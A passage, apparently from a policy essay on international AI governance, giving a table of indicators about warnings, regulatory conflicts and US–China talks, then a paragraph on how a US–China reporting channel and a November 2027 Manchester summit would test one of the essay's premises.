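| Joint exercises | Warnings reach someone who can act | Warnings stall between bodies even after repeated practice |
| Conflicting orders to a company | The regulators settle the conflict themselves | The conflict lasts for years |
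| Talks with Washington and Beijing | Both accept single duties and reject a package | Both reject single duties but will trade concessions in a package |

If both governments reject both single duties and packages, and change their minds only after a disaster, Chatham House's view will look right. The US–China channel is an early test. If the two governments staff it, agree on a threshold and require their companies to report, they will have accepted a narrow duty without a catastrophe. If they have done none of this by the Manchester summit in November 2027, the fourth premise will be much harder to defend.
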